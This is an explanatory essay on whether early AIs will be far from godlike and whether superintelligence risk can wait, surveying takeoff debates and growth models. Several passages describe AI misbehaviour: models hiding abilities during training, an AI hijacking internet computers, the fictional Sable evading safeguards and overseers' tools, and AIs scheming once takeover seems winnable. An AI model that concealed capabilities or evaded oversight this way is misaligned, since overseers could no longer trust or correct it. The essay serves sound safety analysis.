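# Is superintelligent AI a distant concern or a present priority? The argument that early AIs will not be godlike

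## What the argument claims and what its terms mean

Many people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become very powerful also expect it to get there in stages. They think the first highly capable systems will be useful, fallible and far from all-powerful, and that people will build anything much stronger later, with help from those systems. Some of them conclude that worrying about godlike AI can wait. This argument has no settled name, but "the timeline argument" is a fair label because it depends on the order and timing of events.

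The question matters in practice because developers are already trying to build the systems it concerns. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe human-level AI as a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. Researchers, funders and governments therefore have to decide how much effort to devote to the systems that may arrive soon and how much to whatever might follow.

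### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. A single AGI could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and fix its software, each about as well as the person now paid to do it. Definitions differ in the level of skill they require. Genewein and colleagues ask for the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, while Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Both definitions require breadth, so an AI can outdo people at particular tasks without being an AGI. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, yet they still judge current models not general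 enough to qualify. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, so "human-level" better describes its weaker abilities.

*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, does not count because it could only play Go. Genewein and colleagues offer an unusually concrete threshold. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field, working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It would need perhaps a tenth of the time to do so.

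That leaves a wide range of capability between AGI and superintelligence. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, uses the term *intermediate superintelligence* for AI that modestly exceeds humans at almost all economically meaningful tasks. Such an AI might run a laboratory better than any human director but still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

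*Godlike AI* is the most extreme form of superintelligence, a system so capable that humanity as a whole could not resist or check it. The current use of the phrase traces to an April 2023 essay in the *Financial Times* by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) reproduced a passage in which Hogarth wrote that "God-like AI could be a force beyond our control or understanding" and that it might make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Hogarth wanted to slow the race to AGI, so the essay treated AGI and godlike AI as one thing, whereas the timeline argument separates them.

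An AI could also be superintelligent without being godlike. Genewein and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physical limits and the inherent difficulty of some computations would constrain it. They do not consider it certain that such a system could cure ageing or rearrange matter with tiny robots. One can imagine a system that outthinks every research institute on Earth and still loses a struggle against governments that control its electricity.

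*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, illustrates its possible speeds with a made-up IQ scale on which the average person scores 100 and Einstein 200. In the slow case, computers gain two points a year, matching the average person in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. In the moderate case, AI is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 but far surpasses Einstein in 2066. In the fast case, the same change takes days or weeks.

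People often use "gradual" to mean both slow and smooth. A slow takeoff takes a long time, while a smooth one has no large jumps in capability, however long it lasts. Shah and colleagues assume smoothness. They expect no large jumps as long as the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power and research effort, grow fairly gradually. They set no limit on how fast a takeoff could happen, and think it plausible that automated research will greatly speed up progress. A smooth takeoff could pass through every intermediate level of ability within a year.

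*Recursive self-improvement* is AI contributing to the research that produces its more capable successors. The cases people expect soonest are more ordinary than a program rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI is already creating or selecting better training data for the next generation of models. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do much the same research that human researchers do now, and defer the possibility that a system edits its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If this sharply accelerates AI progress, the result is an *intelligence explosion*. A *software intelligence explosion* is one driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of computer chips held fixed.

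*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Shah and colleagues give an example of misalignment in which a system confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, and human overseers check them without finding the errors. *Bootstrapped alignment* is the plan of using each generation of aligned AI to help align the next, more capable one. For example, developers who have good reason to trust a model could use it to design and check the training of its successor.

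### The argument in five steps

With those terms in hand, the timeline argument runs as follows.

1. The first highly capable AIs will be far from superintelligent.
2. A substantial interval will separate them from superintelligence.
3. Humans and those AIs will build superintelligence jointly.
4. The humans and AIs of that time will be better placed than people are today to make it safe.
5. So concern about superintelligence can wait.

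Steps 1 to 4 are forecasts, which will eventually turn out true or false. Until then, evidence can make them more or less likely. Step 5 is a judgment about priorities. It depends on the forecasts, on what work done today could achieve, and on what else the same people and money could do. Many people accept all four forecasts and reject the judgment without contradicting themselves.

Each forecast can be read in more than one way. Step 1 can mean that early AIs will fall short of superintelligence, or that they will be unable to overpower humanity, and sceptics often mean the second. For example, *The bullseye framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a computational physicist, argues that nearly all AGIs will be fallible and beatable, and worst at tasks they weren't built for, such as conquering the planet. That claim is about godlike AI and leaves open how clever a fallible,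 beatable system might be.

Step 2 does not specify how long the interval lasts. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow takeoff in which AI takes fifty years to get from the intelligence of an average human to that of Einstein. Newman, like the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, expects gradual progress, and thinks intermediate superintelligence will last for years if not decades. The interval is "substantial" if it is long enough for whatever work people have put off until then.

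The word "jointly" in step 3 also covers a wide range of arrangements, from human scientists directing research while AI systems run the experiments to AI systems doing the research while humans approve the budget. Shah and colleagues expect that automated researchers may make human ones obsolete before superintelligence arrives. Genewein and colleagues consider but do not adopt a definition under which superintelligence begins only when adding a large group of humans to the system no longer improves its performance. On that definition, the human partners would no longer be contributing to performance by the time the partnership reached its goal.

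Step 4 combines two advantages that later workers might have, better information and better tools. Shah and colleagues argue that safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how a dangerous capability comes about, and that earlier AIs, already aligned, would align later ones better than humans would. But they note that an AI that its developers have contained but not aligned may not "try its best" at aligning its successor.

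The *Superintelligence FAQ* presents almost all of the reasoning from step 4 to step 5, then doubts that takeoff will be slow. According to the FAQ, if takeoff is slow, the superintelligent AIs of 2190 will surprise nobody, and planning for them today would achieve little because people in 2070 will be far better equipped to do it.

The timeline argument is often confused with the objection that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) calls this objection "Too Far" and lists it among objections about priorities, separately from technical ones. The same group includes the view that a soft (slow) takeoff is likely and will leave time to prepare. The timeline argument depends on the interval after capable AI arrives rather than the wait from today, so someone who expects AGI next year can still make it.

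### Early statements

The idea that machines would help build their successors predates the hope that there is time to spare. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*.

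Good's picture thus partly resembles steps 3 and 4, since a machine teaches people how to keep it safe. But people do little of the building. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good also did not advise delay, and the abstract opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

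Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave a short version of the forecast in a Reddit question-and-answer session on 28 January 2015. Asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, Gates replied that machines would at first "do a lot of jobs for us and not be super intelligent", which should be good if people managed it well, and that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. This is close to steps 1 and 2, but Gates did not go on to step 5. He began his answer by saying he was concerned about superintelligence. He ended it by agreeing with Elon Musk, who was already warning of the danger, and saying he did not "understand why some people are not concerned" (Quartz, *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*). *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) quotes the answer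 without that last sentence and calls Gates "a little more circumspect" than Musk. The omission makes the answer read more like a reason for patience.

A few weeks later, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known comparison in favour of waiting. In an interview now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on stopping AI from turning evil to work on overpopulation on Mars. Centuries from now, people might be dying of pollution on a colonised Mars and the problem would be pressing, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and he could not see how to work usefully on something so distant. He also thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because the machine translation systems of the day had taken in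 far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people did.

Ng used the comparison repeatedly. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he applied it to "killer robots" at a conference in San Francisco. He applied it to "evil superintelligence" in a Quora answer, which HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. Ng's argument is "Too Far" in Yampolskiy's terms, but listeners can take the same advice from it as from the timeline argument.

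### Three conclusions

People who find some or all of the forecasts convincing disagree about what to do. Some would ignore advanced AI for now. Others would work on the early systems and leave superintelligence for later. Still others would work on both at once, in varying proportions.

Ng is the clearest example of someone setting advanced AI aside. He did expect AI to push people out of their jobs faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers, and he wanted AI's creators to take responsibility for that. But in the Quora answer he complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom". The economist Robin Hanson has also argued for waiting, on different grounds.

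Shah and colleagues are the main example of *deferral* in a narrower sense, which is leaving work on a problem until more is known or better tools exist. In their view, researchers can either start on safeguards against a risk now or wait for more evidence about the capabilities behind it, which may show that the worry was unfounded. Their own programme covers AI systems as able as very skilled people, including systems that do AI research and, up to a point, systems whose concepts humans struggle to follow. It leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, because nobody yet knows what abilities would create them. They rely on progress being smooth enough to reveal those risks before they do harm, provided that safety research speeds up along with everything else. Their case for deferral does not depend on powerful AI being far off. Unlike Ng, who put the danger centuries away,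 they find it plausible that developers will have powerful AI by 2030, and they see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level.

Newman comes nearest to asking for attention to both early systems and superintelligence. He thinks discussions of superintelligence tend to dwell on the endgame, when systems stand to humans as humans do to mice, and that the period just above human level deserves attention as well. He expects much of the critical safety work to happen in that period, with help from general-purpose AIs, but he also treats its beginning as the deadline for being able to manage systems smarter than people. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, doubt that the effort needs dividing, because many technical problems matter for both near-term and long-term AI. For problems that belong to only one, the split will depend on how long a person expects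 the interval between early systems and superintelligence to last. Someone who expects thirty years can put nearly all their effort into the early systems and revise the plan several times before superintelligence is close, while someone who expects two years has little room to revise it.

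## Theoretical arguments about a gradual or sudden rise

Nobody has yet observed an AI go from human level to superintelligence, so the dispute over how suddenly this might happen has been mostly theoretical. The dispute bears directly on the first step of the timeline argument, because an AI's early weakness would hardly matter if it could become overwhelmingly powerful within a week.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought a single AI could well "foom", or improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. He and Hanson spent the last weeks of 2008 arguing about this on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, the transcript of a live debate from 2011, and a summary by Kaj Sotala that quantifies their disagreement. Hanson put the chance that one hand-coded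 AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Hanson told the 2011 audience that somebody ought to be working on that possibility, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

### Yudkowsky on runaway feedback

Yudkowsky's main argument, set out in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), is about feedback, which he illustrated with bonds. An investor who spends the interest collects the same amount every year, so the running total rises in a straight line, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest instead, growth is proportional to the total, dy/dt = my, which produces an exponential curve, e^(mt). Human researchers, whose brains stay much the same, have already made computers improve exponentially. Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if progress kept following an exponential curve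 once the improving computers did the research.

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to die out or to accelerate rapidly, and compared it to a pile of uranium. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others, and the reaction dies out or explodes depending on how many further splits each one causes. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to half an improvement more, progress stops after a total of two improvements, including the first. If each leads to two more, the tenth round brings 1,024. Steady growth requires an average very close to one, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why diminishing returns should be exactly strong enough to keep it there.

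An AI could also cross the threshold by acquiring hardware. Yudkowsky imagined one running on a thousand processors, whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years shrink to five, and every later improvement also runs on the extra hardware. He expected the real foom to come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's textbook, because it could then redesign all of itself.

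None of these arguments determines how fast a takeoff would be. As a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out, m in the equation can take any value, and the equation doesn't separate fast from slow. If m is 0.02 a year, capability doubles every 35 years, and if m is 250 it doubles every day. The uranium comparison doesn't set a speed either, since ten rounds of improvement take ten years if each one needs a year of experiments. Yudkowsky agreed that no calculation could predict the course of a takeoff and made only a qualitative forecast. He expected it to look fast because computers are fast. A 2 GHz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He considered that range a narrow window for the growth rate to fall in.

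Yudkowsky did not insist on a week, however. He wrote in the exchange with Hanson that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". He also expected that it would first take years to push an AI up to the critical point. So even Yudkowsky's early AIs are weak for a while, and his case most weakens the second step of the timeline argument, the substantial interval.

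### Hanson on lumpy innovation

Hanson thought the outcome depended on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning whether it comes in a few large pieces or many small ones. A single team can leap past the rest of the world only if it finds a very large piece. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a tight loop of self-improvement were enough, this team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Useful tools turned out to need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to recursion. A mouse helps an engineer write software but doesn't change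 the engineer's brain, whereas an AI could redesign itself.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson turned to citations for more systematic evidence, calling them one of the best available measures of lumpiness. Most papers receive few citations, and the handful with the most account for a fairly small share of the total. His post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) adds that citations follow the same curve in most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. Unusually lumpy AI research should produce a different curve, but Hanson expected AI to fit the usual one. He also told AI Impacts that he recalled, without giving figures, a record of the best locomotive at each date from about 1800, measured by speed or energy efficiency. Progress was not quite smooth, but the biggest jumps made up a small part of the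 total improvement.

Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. Hanson supposed that human-level AI was two centuries away on average. If it required one great discovery that could come at any time, it would have a half-percent chance of arriving next year, which he thought high enough to justify doing something. If it required many small advances, it would take about two centuries, give or take perhaps 10%. A hundred equal and independent advances would give about that margin, because the relative spread of the total time shrinks with the square root of their number.

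The citation evidence is indirect, as Hanson acknowledged. Researchers might cite papers according to how the papers rank within a field, in which case the citation curve would look the same however large the top advances were. A reader of the 2018 post raised a harder objection. Many small improvements went into the first atomic bomb, and none alone produced an explosion, but together they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. Steady research can therefore produce a sudden result if nothing works until the last part is in place. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used nothing humans had learned about Go and played better than the original. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, should barely change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

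Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about the origin of humans. Yudkowsky noted that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same gross anatomy. He took this as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, where a few last changes make a mind vastly more powerful. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson credited culture instead. He argued that language and free hands let humans accumulate one another's discoveries, and that culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it. Both accounts contain a threshold, but Hanson's applies to a whole population that shares what it learns, so it offers little support for the idea that one machine could get ahead alone.

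*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) checked predictions from the debate against later events and gave Hanson a slight edge. Hanson had said that most AI successes came from applying old methods with more hardware, which is more or less how modern deep learning took off, while Yudkowsky had expected clever algorithms to matter far more. Commenters objected that Hanson had also admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and was unlikely to have predicted that one simple design could learn so many skills. Because the scoring is disputed, the review is weak evidence for either side.

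In the 2018 post, Hanson agreed that change would be rapid once AI could replace nearly all human workers, and denied only that it would be concentrated in one system. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later estimate that the transition to an AI economy would last roughly a decade, and that another, faster transition might follow within a year or two. Hanson thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems. Someone who doubts that such testing is good enough could accept his whole account of innovation and still find that pace alarming.

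### Christiano on weaker precursors

Paul Christiano's argument for the first step concerns what comes just before an all-powerful AI, and it needs no general theory of innovation. He made it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He warns that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, but several of them fit together.

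Christiano starts from an example Yudkowsky often uses, an AI that could build molecular machines and use them to overpower humanity. He argues that developers will first be able to make a slightly weaker AI that does something slightly less impressive. By the time the stronger AI is possible, he expects earlier ones to have either radically advanced human research or killed people "in more boring ways". The stronger AI would therefore arrive in a world that earlier AIs had already transformed.

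The earlier AIs could get around this by hiding what they can do and waiting for a better moment. Christiano thinks training makes that unlikely. Developers repeatedly adjust a model towards whatever scores well, and they want results that look impressive. A model that held back would score worse, and further training would push it to stop.

Christiano also doubts that there will be a moment when AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He expects AI systems to do research and development much as people do, at first by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. They will be somewhat useful for this well before they can double the pace of AI research, and by the time they can, he argues, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. Developers can keep training a system as its ability rises, so they don't have to train it only while it is weak and hope that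 its behaviour survives a sudden jump in ability. He expects early systems to carry out big projects by combining skills learned on smaller tasks, working with many humans at first and fewer over time. This is close to the joint construction in the third step of the timeline argument.

The point about hiding abilities is weaker than the rest. Training discourages a model from holding back on the tasks that developers score, but it has no direct effect on abilities that nobody tests, so a model could do excellent work on the scored tasks while hiding other abilities. Whether earlier systems are only "slightly weaker" also depends on how developers proceed. If a company uses ten times as much computing power for each new model as for the last, it may skip several levels of ability.

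Even if every point holds, the argument establishes the order of events but not their timing. Christiano accepts that weaker AIs will come first, yet concedes a great deal to Yudkowsky about how quickly stronger ones will follow. He expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" and sees no strong technological hurdle around the human level. Extrapolating from existing progress, he expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones, and thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to a large majority of it in a few years. In his view, the transition from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world is more likely to take years than decades, and there is "a real chance that it's months". He also doubts that people will agree that AI is dangerous before it poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year.

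### Newman on compounding ability

How long the interval lasts depends partly on how much more a slightly cleverer AI can get done. In the Second Thoughts essay on intermediate superintelligence, Newman models a complex task as a tree of subtasks, each of which breaks down further until the steps are simple enough to do intuitively. Skill matters at every level, and the differences multiply. A weak programmer might plan twice as many steps as necessary and take twice as long over each one, so the project takes four times as long. Someone 20% faster at each of five levels would be about two and a half times as fast overall.

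Newman illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. To find how far it flies, one can add up an infinite series of ever shorter trips, beginning with one of 12 miles. Or one can notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. A person who misses the short cut and cannot sum the series gets no answer at all. (The mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have summed the series instantly, and Newman admits to being unsure what that does to the theory.)

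On this model, a small gain in ability can move a task from impossible to easy, so an AI may go from incompetent to highly competent at it within one generation. Tasks differ in difficulty, though, and Newman expects AI to master them in order of difficulty, with the most complex and novel work probably coming last. Ability can therefore jump suddenly on individual tasks while rising gradually overall. These jumps also make it risky to assume that an AI that fails at a task today will still fail next year.

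The effect on AI research is harder to predict, because much of that work is routine or involves waiting for expensive hardware to train a model. If 20% of a project is waiting for experiments, researchers who think a thousand times faster will finish it only about five times faster. Newman notes that a million Einsteins working together would still spend much of their time waiting. Exceeding human ability on open-ended problems may also become steadily harder. The best chess programs beat every human, but Newman doubts that one could beat the world champion if it gave up its queen at the start.

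Newman does not treat these limits as decisive. A cleverer researcher learns more from each experiment and needs fewer, and human researchers may routinely miss breakthroughs that the data already supports. He cannot tell whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI development, and suggests preparing for both. Growth models try to narrow that range. Until they do, his forecast that intermediate superintelligence will last for years depends on the guess that experiments and hardware will slow AI progress.

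### Collier and Harms on the need for a sudden break

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, revived the dispute in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Clara Collier's review in the magazine *Asterisk*, *More Was Possible* (2025), objected that this conclusion requires a kind of sudden leap that the book hardly defends. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets one shot at aligning a superintelligence and so cannot learn from its mistakes. Collier thought this made sense only if present AIs were so unlike the eventual superintelligence that studying them could teach researchers nothing. A fast takeoff might make them that different, but the book gives it two sentences in the introduction. She added that AI had already spent plenty of time between the intelligence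 of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a gap Yudkowsky once expected it to cross almost at once.

According to Collier, Yudkowsky said in response to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. She disagreed, writing that without "some radical discontinuity" it was very hard to believe that doom was certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

Max Harms, who works on alignment, sided with Yudkowsky in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He pointed out that Sable, the AI that takes over the world in the book's story, cannot improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only well after humanity has lost control. Most of the book's other claims, such as that AI minds are alien and that almost any AI would find power useful, hold at any speed of takeoff. Harms also objected to treating "continuous" as a synonym for "slow". *AI 2027*,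 a widely read scenario, extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion.

In the comments, Collier agreed that the first version of her review had gone too far in calling an intelligence explosion essential to everything in the book. She still held that the book's scenario requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. In the story, engineers leave the AI Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it finds a way around its safeguards that no earlier model had found. Another commenter replied that this was a difference of degree, because earlier models in the story had thought about avoiding retraining and Sable had become clever enough to succeed. The commenter also corrected Collier by pointing out that engineers had designed Sable to reason in something other than human language. A third reader thought her point still held,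 because Sable later develops a new way of thinking that both makes it more capable and defeats its overseers' tools.

Sable's abilities may therefore rise fairly smoothly while the safeguards fail all at once, just as a burglar's skill can improve a little each month while a locked door stays shut until the night he gets it open. As Collier argued, whether real safeguards would fail like that depends on the particular safeguards and AI, and a story cannot settle it.

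Collier objected mainly to the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, who set out to show that nothing anyone plans to do could work. She would have accepted that there was "an unacceptably high chance" of everyone dying, and Harms agreed that the book does not prove the outcome certain. Collier said she did not think gradual progress meant that people would definitely be fine, only that there was a strong argument that they might be. The timeline argument would need a considerably stronger claim to justify waiting.

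### How many tries?

Collier had also written that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Harms was puzzled by this and compared the situation to a killer asteroid spotted late. Engineers already have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge, but they get only one chance to deflect it, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. Similarly, people might learn something useful from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they would still have no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

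In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to clear up confusion about the term. He ties the first critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. On that definition, the first critical try happens only once, even if progress is gradual. If those AIs do try and succeed, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

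Before that point, there can be many less dangerous failures to learn from. For instance, developers might catch an AI attempting a takeover and study what went wrong. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right on the first attempt, such as the moon landing. They usually do so by practising in safer conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that the first critical try has to succeed, but disagrees that experiments beforehand can teach nothing. However, he thinks companies will be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the earlier failures may not force anyone to solve it.

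The rehearsals are useful only if the early AIs resemble the later ones in the ways that matter, and a smooth rise in ability does not guarantee that. Harms points out that a system too weak to take over may not try, simply because it would gain nothing. A new cashier who never steals while the manager is watching may be honest or may just see no chance of getting away with it, and the manager cannot tell which until they leave. The first AI with a real prospect of winning might be the first to scheme seriously. Harms does not claim that it will be, and considers it a hard call.

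Early tools may also be the wrong ones. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the list to which Christiano was replying, Yudkowsky recalls that researchers spent decades building neural networks with a complicated, fragile mathematical function called a sigmoid before widely adopting max(x, 0), which is much simpler and works better. He fears that people will face the first critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids. He does not consider alignment impossible, however, if human science had a hundred years and unlimited retries. A long interval would supply some of that time, which is a reason to want one and to start work before knowing whether it will come.

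Collier doubts that the critical point is a fixed level of intelligence. An AI could outdo human experts across a huge range of ability and still be unable to seize the world alone, because a takeover requires things that intelligence may not provide. The biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in takeover stories without long rounds of real-world experiments. Success would also depend on how people, including those working with other AIs, responded. If each generation of AI helps to improve computer security and monitor the next, a system that could have beaten one year's defences might fail against the next year's. Gradual progress could then postpone the critical try, perhaps for good, provided that someone keeps strengthening the defences.

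Another commenter in the same discussion thought a gradual approach would probably work if it took seriously the kinds of engineering problems the book describes, such as launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. But the commenter mostly saw people using gradual progress as a reason not to face those problems, and expected those people to fail at problems they were not trying to solve.

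## Growth models of the interval before superintelligence

The theoretical arguments do not settle how long the interval will be. Economists and forecasters try to estimate it with models from the economics of innovation, which studies how much extra research it takes to keep a technology improving. Most of these models concern a software intelligence explosion, because a company can switch to a better algorithm far sooner than anyone can build a chip factory.

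### The basic equation

Let S stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let R stand for research effort. The standard equation is:

growth rate of S = c × R^a / S^b

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If a is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the growth rate. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy early gain in AI that could be made only once. If b is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves at half the rate for the same effort.

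While humans do the research, R grows mainly because companies hire more people. Once AI does it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a−b), and each doubling of S takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if a/b is greater than 1. If a/b is less than 1, the software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer.

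An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes six months once AI takes over the research, and superintelligence requires ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement.

| a | b | a/b | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11 months | 84 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
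| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 weeks | 23 months |

The AI in the bottom row starts out no more capable than the one in the top row. After about 19 months, its software has doubled in quality five times, making it 32 times as good as at the start. The remaining five doublings take less than five months. The interval can therefore be short even if early AIs have modest abilities, so the first step of the timeline argument does not by itself support the second.

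The totals depend as much on the starting pace as on the exponents. If the first doubling took two years, every total would be four times as long, and even the fastest case would last nearly eight years.

### From Davidson's model to Forethought's estimates

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was an early attempt to put actual numbers into equations of this kind. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more "effective compute" it would take to automate all of them than to automate 20%. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In Davidson's model, as AI took over more tasks, research sped up and effective compute grew faster, which let AI take over still more tasks.

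With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than those settings assumed, and newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. But Davidson did not claim that the model was a good guide to the period after AI has automated all AI research, which the timeline argument depends on.

Later work focuses on that period, and especially on the ratio a/b. Forecasters can estimate the ratio without knowing either exponent. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew steadily, the extra effort must have been just enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If both tripled every year, the ratio would be 1.

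In 2025, Davidson and Daniel Eth of the research organisation Forethought put the ratio between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, using data from computer vision. Other published estimates that Tadepalli collected have central values from 0.83, based on chess programs, to 1.89, based on language models. Most of the central values favour acceleration, but the ranges include both a slowdown and faster progress than the bottom row of the table shows.

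Even an exact value for the ratio of a to b would not tell us how long the interval lasts, because the amount by which progress speeds up depends on the difference between a and b. The ratio determines only whether it speeds up. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, the ten doublings in the example take 45 months. With a at 0.24 and b at 0.2, the ratio is still 1.2, but the doublings take 53 months. The ratio also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, and AI researchers might duplicate each other's work more or less than people do.

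Davidson and Houlden also needed an estimate of how far software could improve before reaching a limit. They interviewed people about ways to make AI more efficient than the human brain, asked how large the gains might be, and had others review the answers. One of the two later called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that a much wider range would be fair. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

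The philosopher William MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates, rather than ten or more years' worth or a godlike superintelligence. If some measure of AI now doubles every six months, that would mean six to ten doublings in a year instead of two. MacAskill puts the chance of a much larger software explosion at roughly 10–20% and considers the question very much open. He still regards the acceleration as the main challenge AI presents and has argued for slowing it down.

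### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, divides the route to superintelligence into three stages. AI first automates coding, until it could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. AI can then do all the research, and in the last stage it improves itself until it is superintelligent. The group counts an AI as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

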